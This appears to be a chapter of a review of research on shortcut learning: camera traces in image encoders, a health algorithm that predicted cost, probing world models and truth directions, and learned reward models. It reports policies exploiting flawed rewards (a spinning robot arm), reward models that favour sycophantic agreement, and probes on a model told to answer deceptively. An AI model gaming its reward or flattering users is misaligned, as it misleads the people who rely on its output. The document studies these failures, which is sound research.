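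The two machines were the same model but different versions, one from before European certification, so the version may explain some of the difference between them. This weakens the study's boldest claim, because it is still unclear how much two identical machines would differ. The correlation's effect on diagnosis doesn't depend on the answer, and the researchers found the same pattern with a second type of network.

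### Traces of the camera

General-purpose image encoders turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use for search or classification. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that the similarity between two pictures' lists depends on how the pictures were taken and processed as well as on what they show. A search for similar pictures can therefore return different results when the camera or the file compression changes.

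A follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), attributes this sensitivity to people photographing different things in different ways. Among about 40 million captioned web images that still carried camera data, pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time, and pictures of weddings and eyewear differed in aperture. These settings leave traces in the pixels that people hardly notice but that a network trained to predict the subject can use.

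To test this, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet training pictures with 22 different settings of JPEG, an image format that saves space by discarding fine detail. They assigned one setting to each class of object, then varied the share of pictures that received their class's setting, with the rest getting one at random. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each setting belonged to about 45 of them. Even when every picture had its class's setting, the network could only use it to narrow the choice to those 45 or so classes, and still needed the picture's content to choose among them.

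On the original test pictures, a weak link did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but stronger links reduced it more and more. Accuracy rose on test pictures recompressed in the same way as the training set, so a held-out test would have shown an improvement while the network got worse at recognising objects. The researchers examined two classes at the maximum link strength and found that the network's representations of them had almost completely mixed, and were grouped by compression setting instead.

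The networks also became better at detecting traces that nobody had linked to the classes, such as those left by resizing and the make of the camera. They seem to have become sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general. This makes it harder to list the possible shortcuts in advance, but it may make the networks easier to repair. When the researchers trained an extra layer to remove information about JPEG settings from finished encoders, sensitivity to other traces also fell.

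The natural correlations in ImageNet are much weaker than the artificial ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between class and JPEG setting is 0.047 in the standard ImageNet collection and 0.067 in a larger version with more classes. Networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces, though the collections and training recipes also differ in other ways. A network trained on the standard pictures still separated the two example classes reasonably well. The effect therefore looks real but mild in normal training.

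Camera settings had stronger natural associations with subject matter. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images in which the association was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. The network trained on the set with the strongest association was the most easily misled by the camera and the worst at recognising content, and the one trained on the set with the weakest association recognised content best. The researchers strengthened the association by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera settings. This also made the pictures less varied, which may explain part of the gap.

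Reducing sensitivity to the traces went along with better results on unusual pictures. Stojnić and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet in the usual way with one trained while they randomly changed colours, blurred pictures and turned some of them grey, which disturbs the traces.

| Test pictures | Accuracy without the extra changes (%) | Accuracy with them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificially corrupted photographs | 44.2 | 45.0 |
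| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| Sketches | 26.4 | 30.0 |

These gains can't all be credited to the camera traces. Most sketches have no colour, so a network trained on greyscale images should do better on them anyway.

The traces are useful for telling AI-generated pictures from real photographs, a task in which a detector should find slight irregularities in the pixels. The networks trained with strong links between class and compression did this better than the ordinary one.

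### How common is the failure?

Experiments so far show that classifiers learn such shortcuts, and the experiments that vary the correlation also measure how the damage grows with it. They don't show what share of the models in use have the problem, because researchers look for shortcuts where they suspect them, and a finding that a network uses the right part of the picture makes a less interesting paper. In several of the experiments, the researchers also set the strength of the correlation themselves. Estimating the share would require a random sample of deployed models and, for each one, test cases in which the likely shortcuts no longer work. Outsiders can seldom do this because companies keep their models and data private.

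### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues got access to the records of one widely used commercial system and published their analysis in *Science* in 2019. American hospitals and insurers used the system to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as more attention from nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimated that tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year.

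The intended property was a patient's need for care. Need is hard to measure, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year. Cost is a reasonable proxy because sick people generally use more health care, but people also cost less when they have trouble getting care or when doctors treat them differently. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients.

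The researchers examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

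This failure differs from the others because the label itself was the proxy. The X-ray networks had correct labels and found an easier way to predict them, whereas this algorithm was trained to predict cost and did so well. A held-out test uses the same label, so it would not have revealed the problem, and neither would a test at another hospital that also measured cost. More data or a better network would only have made the forecast of spending more accurate.

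To estimate the effect on admissions, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained two models on the same inputs, one to predict total cost and the other to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Among the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores, 14.1 per cent were Black under the cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. The choice of label accounts for the difference.

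The company that made the algorithm then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84 per cent, to 7,758.

Even the count of chronic conditions is a proxy for need. It includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed and recorded, so a person who rarely sees a doctor can look healthier than they are. The new label weakened the link between the score and access to care, but someone with an undiagnosed illness could still score too low.

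## Do accurate models represent the things their makers think they represent?

Medical records gave Obermeyer and colleagues another measure of need, so they could show that the health algorithm predicted cost instead. Developers often want to know whether a model that predicts its data well has also learned what produces the data, which is harder to determine. Kepler's ellipses predict the positions of planets very accurately, but Newton's laws also let us calculate how hard the sun pulls on each planet. A network trained on planetary positions might learn either or neither, and its predictions alone would not show which.

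Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for this by looking at how a trained model learns something new. Their method, the inductive bias probe, compares the model with a postulated world model, which consists of a set of possible states and a rule that assigns a state to every input. In a board game, the input could be a list of moves and the state the position on the board. The simplest version has four steps:

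1. Invent a small data set whose outputs depend only on the state. A coin flip gives each state a label of 0 or 1, and every input that leads to that state gets the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this data set, which means training it a little further, and record the copy's answers on other inputs.
3. Repeat with new coin flips and a fresh copy. Vafa and colleagues used 100 data sets of 100 examples each.
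4. Compare the answers that each copy gives to pairs of inputs.

The probe does not measure accuracy, because a small data set leaves open what the label of an unseen state should be. It measures which inputs the copies treat as alike:

R-IB = share of identical answers among pairs of inputs in the same state

D-IB = 1 − share of identical answers among pairs of inputs in different states

Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line. Sequence A is "right, stay, stay" and ends at position 2. Sequence B, "right, right, left", also ends at position 2, and sequence C, "right, right, stay", ends at position 3. Now take a model that ignores positions and registers only whether a sequence begins with two moves to the right. If the small data sets contain examples like A and C, its copies answer as follows:

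| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | A (position 2) | B (position 2) | C (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B share a position but get the same answer in only two of the four rows, so R-IB is 0.5. A and C match in two rows and B and C in all four, so D-IB is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. A model that tracked position would give A and B the same answer in every row, so it would score 1 on R-IB and 0.5 on D-IB. Its expected D-IB could not exceed 0.5, because two coin flips match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed, because a model that gave every input the same answer would get a perfect R-IB.

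### Orbits without gravity

For their main experiment, the researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the network on simple functions of this state. The copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

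They also fine-tuned the network to predict force itself. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out distance altogether.

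A simple method with access to the true states recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the task was feasible. A search that has to return a short formula will return one even for erratic predictions, so I think the safer conclusion is that the network's predictions followed no stable law, rather than that the network stored five different laws.

Three large language models from 2025 also did poorly when prompted with a planet's positions and 10 of its 450 force values. However, the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

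### Boards that allow the same moves

In the board game Othello, a new disc turns over any enemy discs it traps, so anyone with only a list of moves must replay the game to know the board. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on such lists from 20 million games. The networks' top choice for the next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time. On a simpler task, which followed a walker along a line of five positions, their top choice was always legal. The table gives the rescaled probe scores for the transformer and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The untrained networks learned the small data sets from scratch.

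| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained on sequences | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

The LSTM learned the line fairly well, and the transformer learned it less well. In Othello, training on millions of games did not improve the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB, so it distinguished between different boards less well than an untrained network did.

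The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for such pairs and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other networks showed the same gap. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The training would explain this, because a network can predict legal moves almost as well without distinguishing boards that permit the same ones.

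These scores depend on the number of examples per data set. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB on Othello was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500, they were 0.578 and 0.853. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for an untrained one. Its training on games must therefore have taught it a good deal about the discs, even if it did not rely on the board when it had few examples to learn from.

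### What a linear probe can show

Most research on this question instead studies a network's activations, the numbers that make up its internal representation. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as the truth of a sentence, from the activations of one layer. Like the toy tank model, it computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability, with one weight for each activation. Researchers fit the weights to labelled sentences. If the probe does well on new sentences, its weights define a "truth direction" in the space of possible activations.

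A probe that scores well shows that a model's activations contain information about a concept, but the input often contains that information too. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares published probes with a floor, the score that simple features of the input achieve without the model. In one study, probes recovered the age, gender, education and social status of a chatbot's users with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A classifier that used only short runs of text from the conversations scored 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the result does not show whether the model represents its users.

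A linear probe that labelled each Othello square black, white or empty was 74 per cent accurate on a network called Othello-GPT. That is below the 80 per cent baseline obtained by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all the flips. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99 per cent, against a baseline of 81. The network did represent the board, but the first probe missed this because the network encoded each disc relative to the player about to move.

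A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it can learn a shortcut even when the network has the right concept. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of a 32-layer language model onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this form. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly all the false sentences above the true ones. A probe that recognised only whether the city and country match would produce this result, because they match in true sentences without "not" and in false sentences with it.

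Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms, so whether such a study finds truth or something correlated with it depends on the layer it probes. But even in the middle layers, a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe's direction did not capture it.

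Other results are similarly mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes usually failed on new tasks and that most pairs of probe directions were nearly perpendicular, although probes did transfer between different collections of factual questions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes transferred among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

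The best evidence that some of these probes detect more than wording comes from a transfer test that Garg reanalysed. Researchers had trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on claims about Spanish words and their English translations. A classifier given only the text scored 49 per cent on the translations, no better than chance, while the probes scored 97 per cent. The text classifier had scored 97 to 99 per cent on the number statements, so testing on those alone would have given almost no evidence that the probes detected more than wording.

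### Information that the model does not use

A network can also carry information that has no effect on its answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

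*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing activations with replacing them in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes could recover little of the count from them. A poor probe score therefore does not prove that an activation is unimportant.

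Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on a language model instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They broke the activations down into thousands of features and ranked these both by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only by probe weight changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent.

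The 27 per cent is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers had picked those features partly for their influence on the answer. The 6 per cent is more informative, because it shows that most of what the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answers. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a sample of 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, and only 4 from "False" to "True".

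The gap between reading a variable from a model and steering the model with it may be wide throughout training. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied language models of six sizes at eight stages of training each. From the earliest stage, a linear probe could read the chosen variable almost perfectly. But in 43 of the 48 cases, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in a random direction. This is the weakest kind of intervention, applied at a single place in the network, so the models may have used the information in some other way.

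### Concepts with names

Some developers build concepts into a model so that they don't have to search for them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "red fruit" and "circular fruit", and then computes its label, such as "cherry", from those predictions. If the label is wrong, users can look for the concept prediction that caused the error, but this only helps if the predictor called "red fruit" responds to red fruit.

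In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) tested whether each concept predictor uses the part of the picture where its concept lies, a property they call locality. For example, changing the background should not affect a prediction of whether the picture contains red fruit. Many of the models failed, including on data where no shortcut was available. The researchers attribute this to predictors that cannot always tell distinct concepts apart.

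Raman and colleagues used three tests, some more convincing than others. One searches for the change outside the concept's region that most alters the prediction, but it may produce unrealistic pictures. Another records the largest difference in predictions between real pictures in which the concept has the same true value. For the concept "has apple", the apple itself can vary between those pictures, so a predictor that uses only the apple but gets dark apples wrong also does badly. The most direct test covers parts of the picture. Covering the apple should change the prediction, but covering the bowl beside it should not.

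### How varied must a test be?

Good evidence also suggests that some networks do use their world models. Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained Othello-GPT, edited its activations to represent a different board. The network then predicted moves that fitted the new board, even when no real game could have led to it. This is compatible with the poor Othello scores that Vafa and colleagues reported, because a network can use its representation of the board to choose moves without relying on that representation when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples.

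The orbital result has a more specific explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented every bin by an arbitrary list of numbers, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. According to Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, it learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have represented gravity. They gave their own networks plain coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see. Linear probes then found the following, where R² is 1 for a perfect reading:

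| Past positions available | Force, R² | Shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network looked Newtonian when given two positions and Keplerian when given 100. The evidence has the usual weakness of probes, since Liu and colleagues did not check which quantities the networks used. If they are right, the same data led to two different concepts, which is evidence against the hope that learners will naturally arrive at the same ones. The Keplerian network also predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately, so anyone choosing the model with the best predictions would have picked the one further from Newton.

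A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a reason to expect better of agents that cope with many kinds of change. It concerns an agent that makes a decision in an environment where some variables affect others. A causal model of the environment specifies which variables affect which, and how strongly, and so predicts the result of an intervention, a change made to a variable from outside. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below the best achievable average. Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret stays small under a wide enough range of interventions, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions alone. The model's errors shrink in proportion to the regret, and at zero regret the model is exact.

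The tank photographs can illustrate how decisions reveal such a model. Suppose an agent bets on whether the next scene will contain a tank, and 30 per cent of undisturbed scenes do. Somebody then announces that, with probability q, they will drive a tank into the scene. The probability of a tank becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.3, which passes one half at q = 0.286, so the best policy is to switch the bet from "no tank" to "tank" at that point. An observer who sees only where the agent switches can calculate the 30 per cent. If the observer also announces that a machine will cover the sky with cloud, and the switching point does not change, the agent is betting as though clouds do not affect whether a tank is present. The proof extends this procedure to all the variables that influence the score.

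The theorem's conditions are demanding, since the agent must do well under interventions on every one of those variables, including random mixtures of interventions. The theorem covers tasks such as classification, in which the decision does not change the environment, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further. It holds for almost all such tasks, except for finely balanced cases. It concerns the information in the agent's decisions, and does not imply that a probe would find a tidy causal diagram in the activations. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

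The number of test cases therefore matters less than which variables they change independently. The solar systems that Vafa and colleagues held back for testing had new masses and orbits, but their planets all moved in undisturbed ellipses, so a network that only fitted ellipses could predict them perfectly. Giving a planet a sudden push halfway round its orbit would be a better test. A network that calculated forces from the last two positions could follow the planet onto its new path, but the positions from before the push would mislead a network that fitted an ellipse to the whole history.

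The theorem also implies that if an agent's decisions do not reflect the true causal model, then in almost all such tasks some intervention will make the agent do badly, though the proof does not identify which one.

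## What do reward models trained on human judgements actually reward?

A reward model meets unfamiliar inputs as soon as a policy trains on its scores, so it matters what the model learned from its comparisons. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Its formula simplifies to

probability of preferring B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(B) − r(A)))).

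A network computes the two scores, and training adjusts its weights to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. If three raters in four prefer B, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question changes none of the probabilities. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons therefore determine the true reward only up to a shift for each prompt, and that many reward functions can explain the same preferences, no matter how many preferences are collected.

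For example, suppose one reward model for the spoon-feeding robot scores each run as −10 times the spoon's final distance from the mouth in metres. A second model replaces that distance with the signed difference in position, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it.

| Run | Where the spoon ends | Score from distance | Score from signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 cm in front | −3 | −3 |
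| B | 10 cm in front | −1 | −1 |
| C | At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20 cm behind | −2 | +2 |

Both models score B 2 points higher than A, so both give a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88 per cent, that a person prefers B to A. Their predictions match for every comparison among A, B and C. But the first model gives a 12 per cent probability that a person prefers D to C, and the second gives 88 per cent. If the spoon never goes behind the mouth in the training runs, no number of comparisons between those runs can show which model is right.

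### Three robots with high test scores

The feeding robot that Tien and colleagues studied failed in much this way, and so did two others. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on a known true reward and recorded 324 runs, in which they replaced anything from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. They paired every run with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to label the better run in each. They trained a reward model on these pairs and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and repeated this three times.

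In the first task, called Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. The other two tasks are feeding a person and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

| | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test preferences predicted correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
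| Learned reward collected by the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward collected by the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the problem was the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning. The policies trained on that reward collected more of it than the successful policies did, even though they behaved worse.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training runs, faster turning correlated with a slightly higher true reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. Spinning made the arm turn much faster than in any of those runs, so even a small weight produced a large score. The model had correctly ranked a run in which the arm only folded below one in which it reached the target. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch because the model rewarded the movement of two joints.

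More data raised the success rate at feeding from 6 per cent with 780 pairs to 60 per cent with 52,326, but barely helped with the other two tasks. In another simulation, of a running robot called HalfCheetah, the learned reward was clearly wrong only with the smallest data set. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. The failure is therefore not inevitable, and seems less likely when the reward model receives the intended property as a single number.

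### Irrelevant inputs, missing inputs and wrong labels

Some inputs to these reward models, such as the speed at which the Reacher arm turns, play no part in the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed such distractors from Reacher, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing them from the feeding task did not help, because the misleading input there was the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. The true reward depends on the size of that difference, so the designers could not leave it out.

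Hiding relevant inputs from the reward model did more harm. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward otherwise worked well, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent when the reward model could not see what happened to the food. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled its contents. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without seeing the food, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not learn to score the task without this information.

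In the scratching task, the true reward requires the tool to touch the itch at a new point each time without pressing too hard. The reward model had all the positions and forces needed to compute this reward, but it did not learn to do so even with larger networks, more data and the distractors removed. Performance improved greatly once the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched.

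They also simulated four kinds of imperfect rater. One chose at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, one gave less weight to the early part of a run, one skipped pairs in which both runs were bad, and one picked the wrong run 10 per cent of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. The first rater mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs. The one who skipped pairs mislabelled none, so the harm in that case presumably came from the lack of comparisons between bad runs. Accuracy predicted behaviour poorly throughout. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5 per cent that had learned from less data.

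Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, reproduced the problem in a simple grid world where an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in runs that end at the goal, still water coincides with success. A reward model that learns to favor still water will also reward the agent for stopping anywhere else. With standard training, the reward model learned the wrong goal under some of the five random seeds but not others, and this largely determined how well the policies did. The same data can therefore produce a good reward model or a bad one, as D'Amour and colleagues found for classifiers.

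### Inspecting a learned reward

Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how much the score would change if each input changed slightly at each moment of a run. In the feeding task, the effect of the signed difference kept the same direction throughout, whereas a correct reward would have reversed it once the spoon passed the mouth. For Reacher, the map showed the small positive effect of speed. These maps are good for explaining a failure after it has happened, but finding one beforehand would require knowing which way each effect should go, including in situations the training runs never reached.

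They also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a method called EPIC from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Comparing rewards number by number can mislead, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling a reward does not change which policy is best. Neither does shaping, which adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

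to each step's reward, where Φ assigns a value to every state and γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Over a long run these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state.

EPIC first converts both rewards into a standard form that removes any shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

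distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 if the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Tien and colleagues calculated it on the reward model's training data and on the states a policy encountered while learning from the model's scores.

| Reward model | Distance from true reward, reward-training data | Distance from true reward, policy-training data |
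|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Feeding, all relevant inputs | 0.165 | 0.309 |
| Feeding, food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 |

The larger network looked slightly better than the smaller one on the reward-training data, where its correlation with the true reward was about 0.91, but on the policy-training data its correlation was about zero. The noisy labels produced a similar reversal, but this is weak evidence by itself because the correlations were all about 0.95 or higher and came from only three repetitions. When the food was hidden, the learned reward was already almost unrelated to the true one on the reward-training data, so checking it on that data would have been enough to reveal the problem.

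EPIC needs a true reward for comparison, which is seldom available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another, arguing that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be right. This assumes that the methods do not all learn the same shortcut. Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much worse a policy trained on the learned reward can do, provided the coverage distribution includes the steps that the policies take. A broad distribution is more likely to include those steps, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC then evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) later proved that no metric of this type is sound, which means roughly that a small distance does not always guarantee a small loss relative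 to the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies.

Tien and colleagues tried two fixes, and neither worked. They penalised policies for moving away from the reward model's training data, but the policies also exploited errors in the penalty and did even worse. They also collected new preferences as the policy learned, adding ten new runs in each of 50 rounds. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

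### Five language reward models

A language reward model scores responses to prompts. Nobody has a formula for the true reward, so in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) constructed cases where it is clear which answer should score higher, mostly from questions with known answers. They tested five models. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, which ranks reward models by how often they prefer the better response. Three of these came from the Skywork project and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth was an older model from 2023, built on a network called DeBERTa.

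To test for length bias, the researchers collected incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 184 words, and correct ones, averaging 171. They then had a language model lengthen the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The first two rows of the table show how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one.

| | DeBERTa | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | AllenAI Llama 8B |
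|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short right answer preferred to wrong one (%) | 49.5 | 79.3 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| Long right answer preferred to wrong one (%) | 83.7 | 67.5 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 56.2 |
| Accuracy lost when the right answer sounds unsure (points) | 9.4 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| Agreement with a user's wrong answer (%) | 63.3 | 43.1 | 23.7 | 30.8 | 58.3 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length, so its score of 83.7 per cent on long answers came from length alone. The newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had selected training data to stop them from favouring long answers, and the models often scored a wrong answer above a longer right one.

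For the third row, the right answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". This lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. In most of the tests, the models also gave a higher score to a confident wrong answer than to the same answer with this phrase added. A sound reward should do the reverse, since it is better to be unsure of a wrong answer than confident in it.

The last row measures sycophancy. The test used only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. Even the best model favoured the user's wrong answer almost a quarter of the time. When the suggestion was right, agreement ranged from 60.2 per cent for DeBERTa to 99.6 per cent for the AllenAI model. The AllenAI model therefore seems to reward agreement in general.

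The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models tended to favour the first over the last. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions of the right answer was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 to 17.2 points for the newer models.

The evidence for a bias towards particular writing styles is weaker. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each of 4,800 responses was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that was relatively predictable to Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The researchers regard this as contamination by style, but they did not control for the quality of the responses. If text typical of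 Qwen2.5-7B is also better on average, even a perfect reward would show a positive correlation.

### Removing a bias after training

Fein and colleagues divide these faults into simple and complex biases, according to whether removing one direction from the model's activations corrects them. For length, they average the final-layer activations for long right answers, do the same for short ones, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference gives a direction p. The corrected activations are

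h − α(p · h)p,

where h is the original list of activations, p · h measures how far h points along p, and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1, the correction removes that component completely. The last layer then computes the reward as usual, so developers do not have to retrain the model.

This worked fairly well for length. Accuracy on long right answers rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent for the AllenAI model and from 71.0 to 81.4 per cent for the larger Skywork Qwen model, while accuracy on short answers hardly changed. The Skywork Llama model's improvement was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, which is reasonable because it could not recognise right answers even before the change.

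The correction almost eliminated the penalty for sounding unsure, leaving between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The models still preferred the direct version of a right answer more often when they had ranked the answers correctly, so the correction did not make them favour uncertainty indiscriminately. A related test labelled each right answer with low, medium or high confidence and measured how strongly a model's preference for higher labels correlated with getting the question right. Full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model, so the direction must have carried useful information about correctness in the Llama model. Halving the strength of the correction avoided this loss.

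On multiple-choice mathematics, DeBERTa's variation with answer order fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but the Skywork Llama model's stayed at about 7.6.

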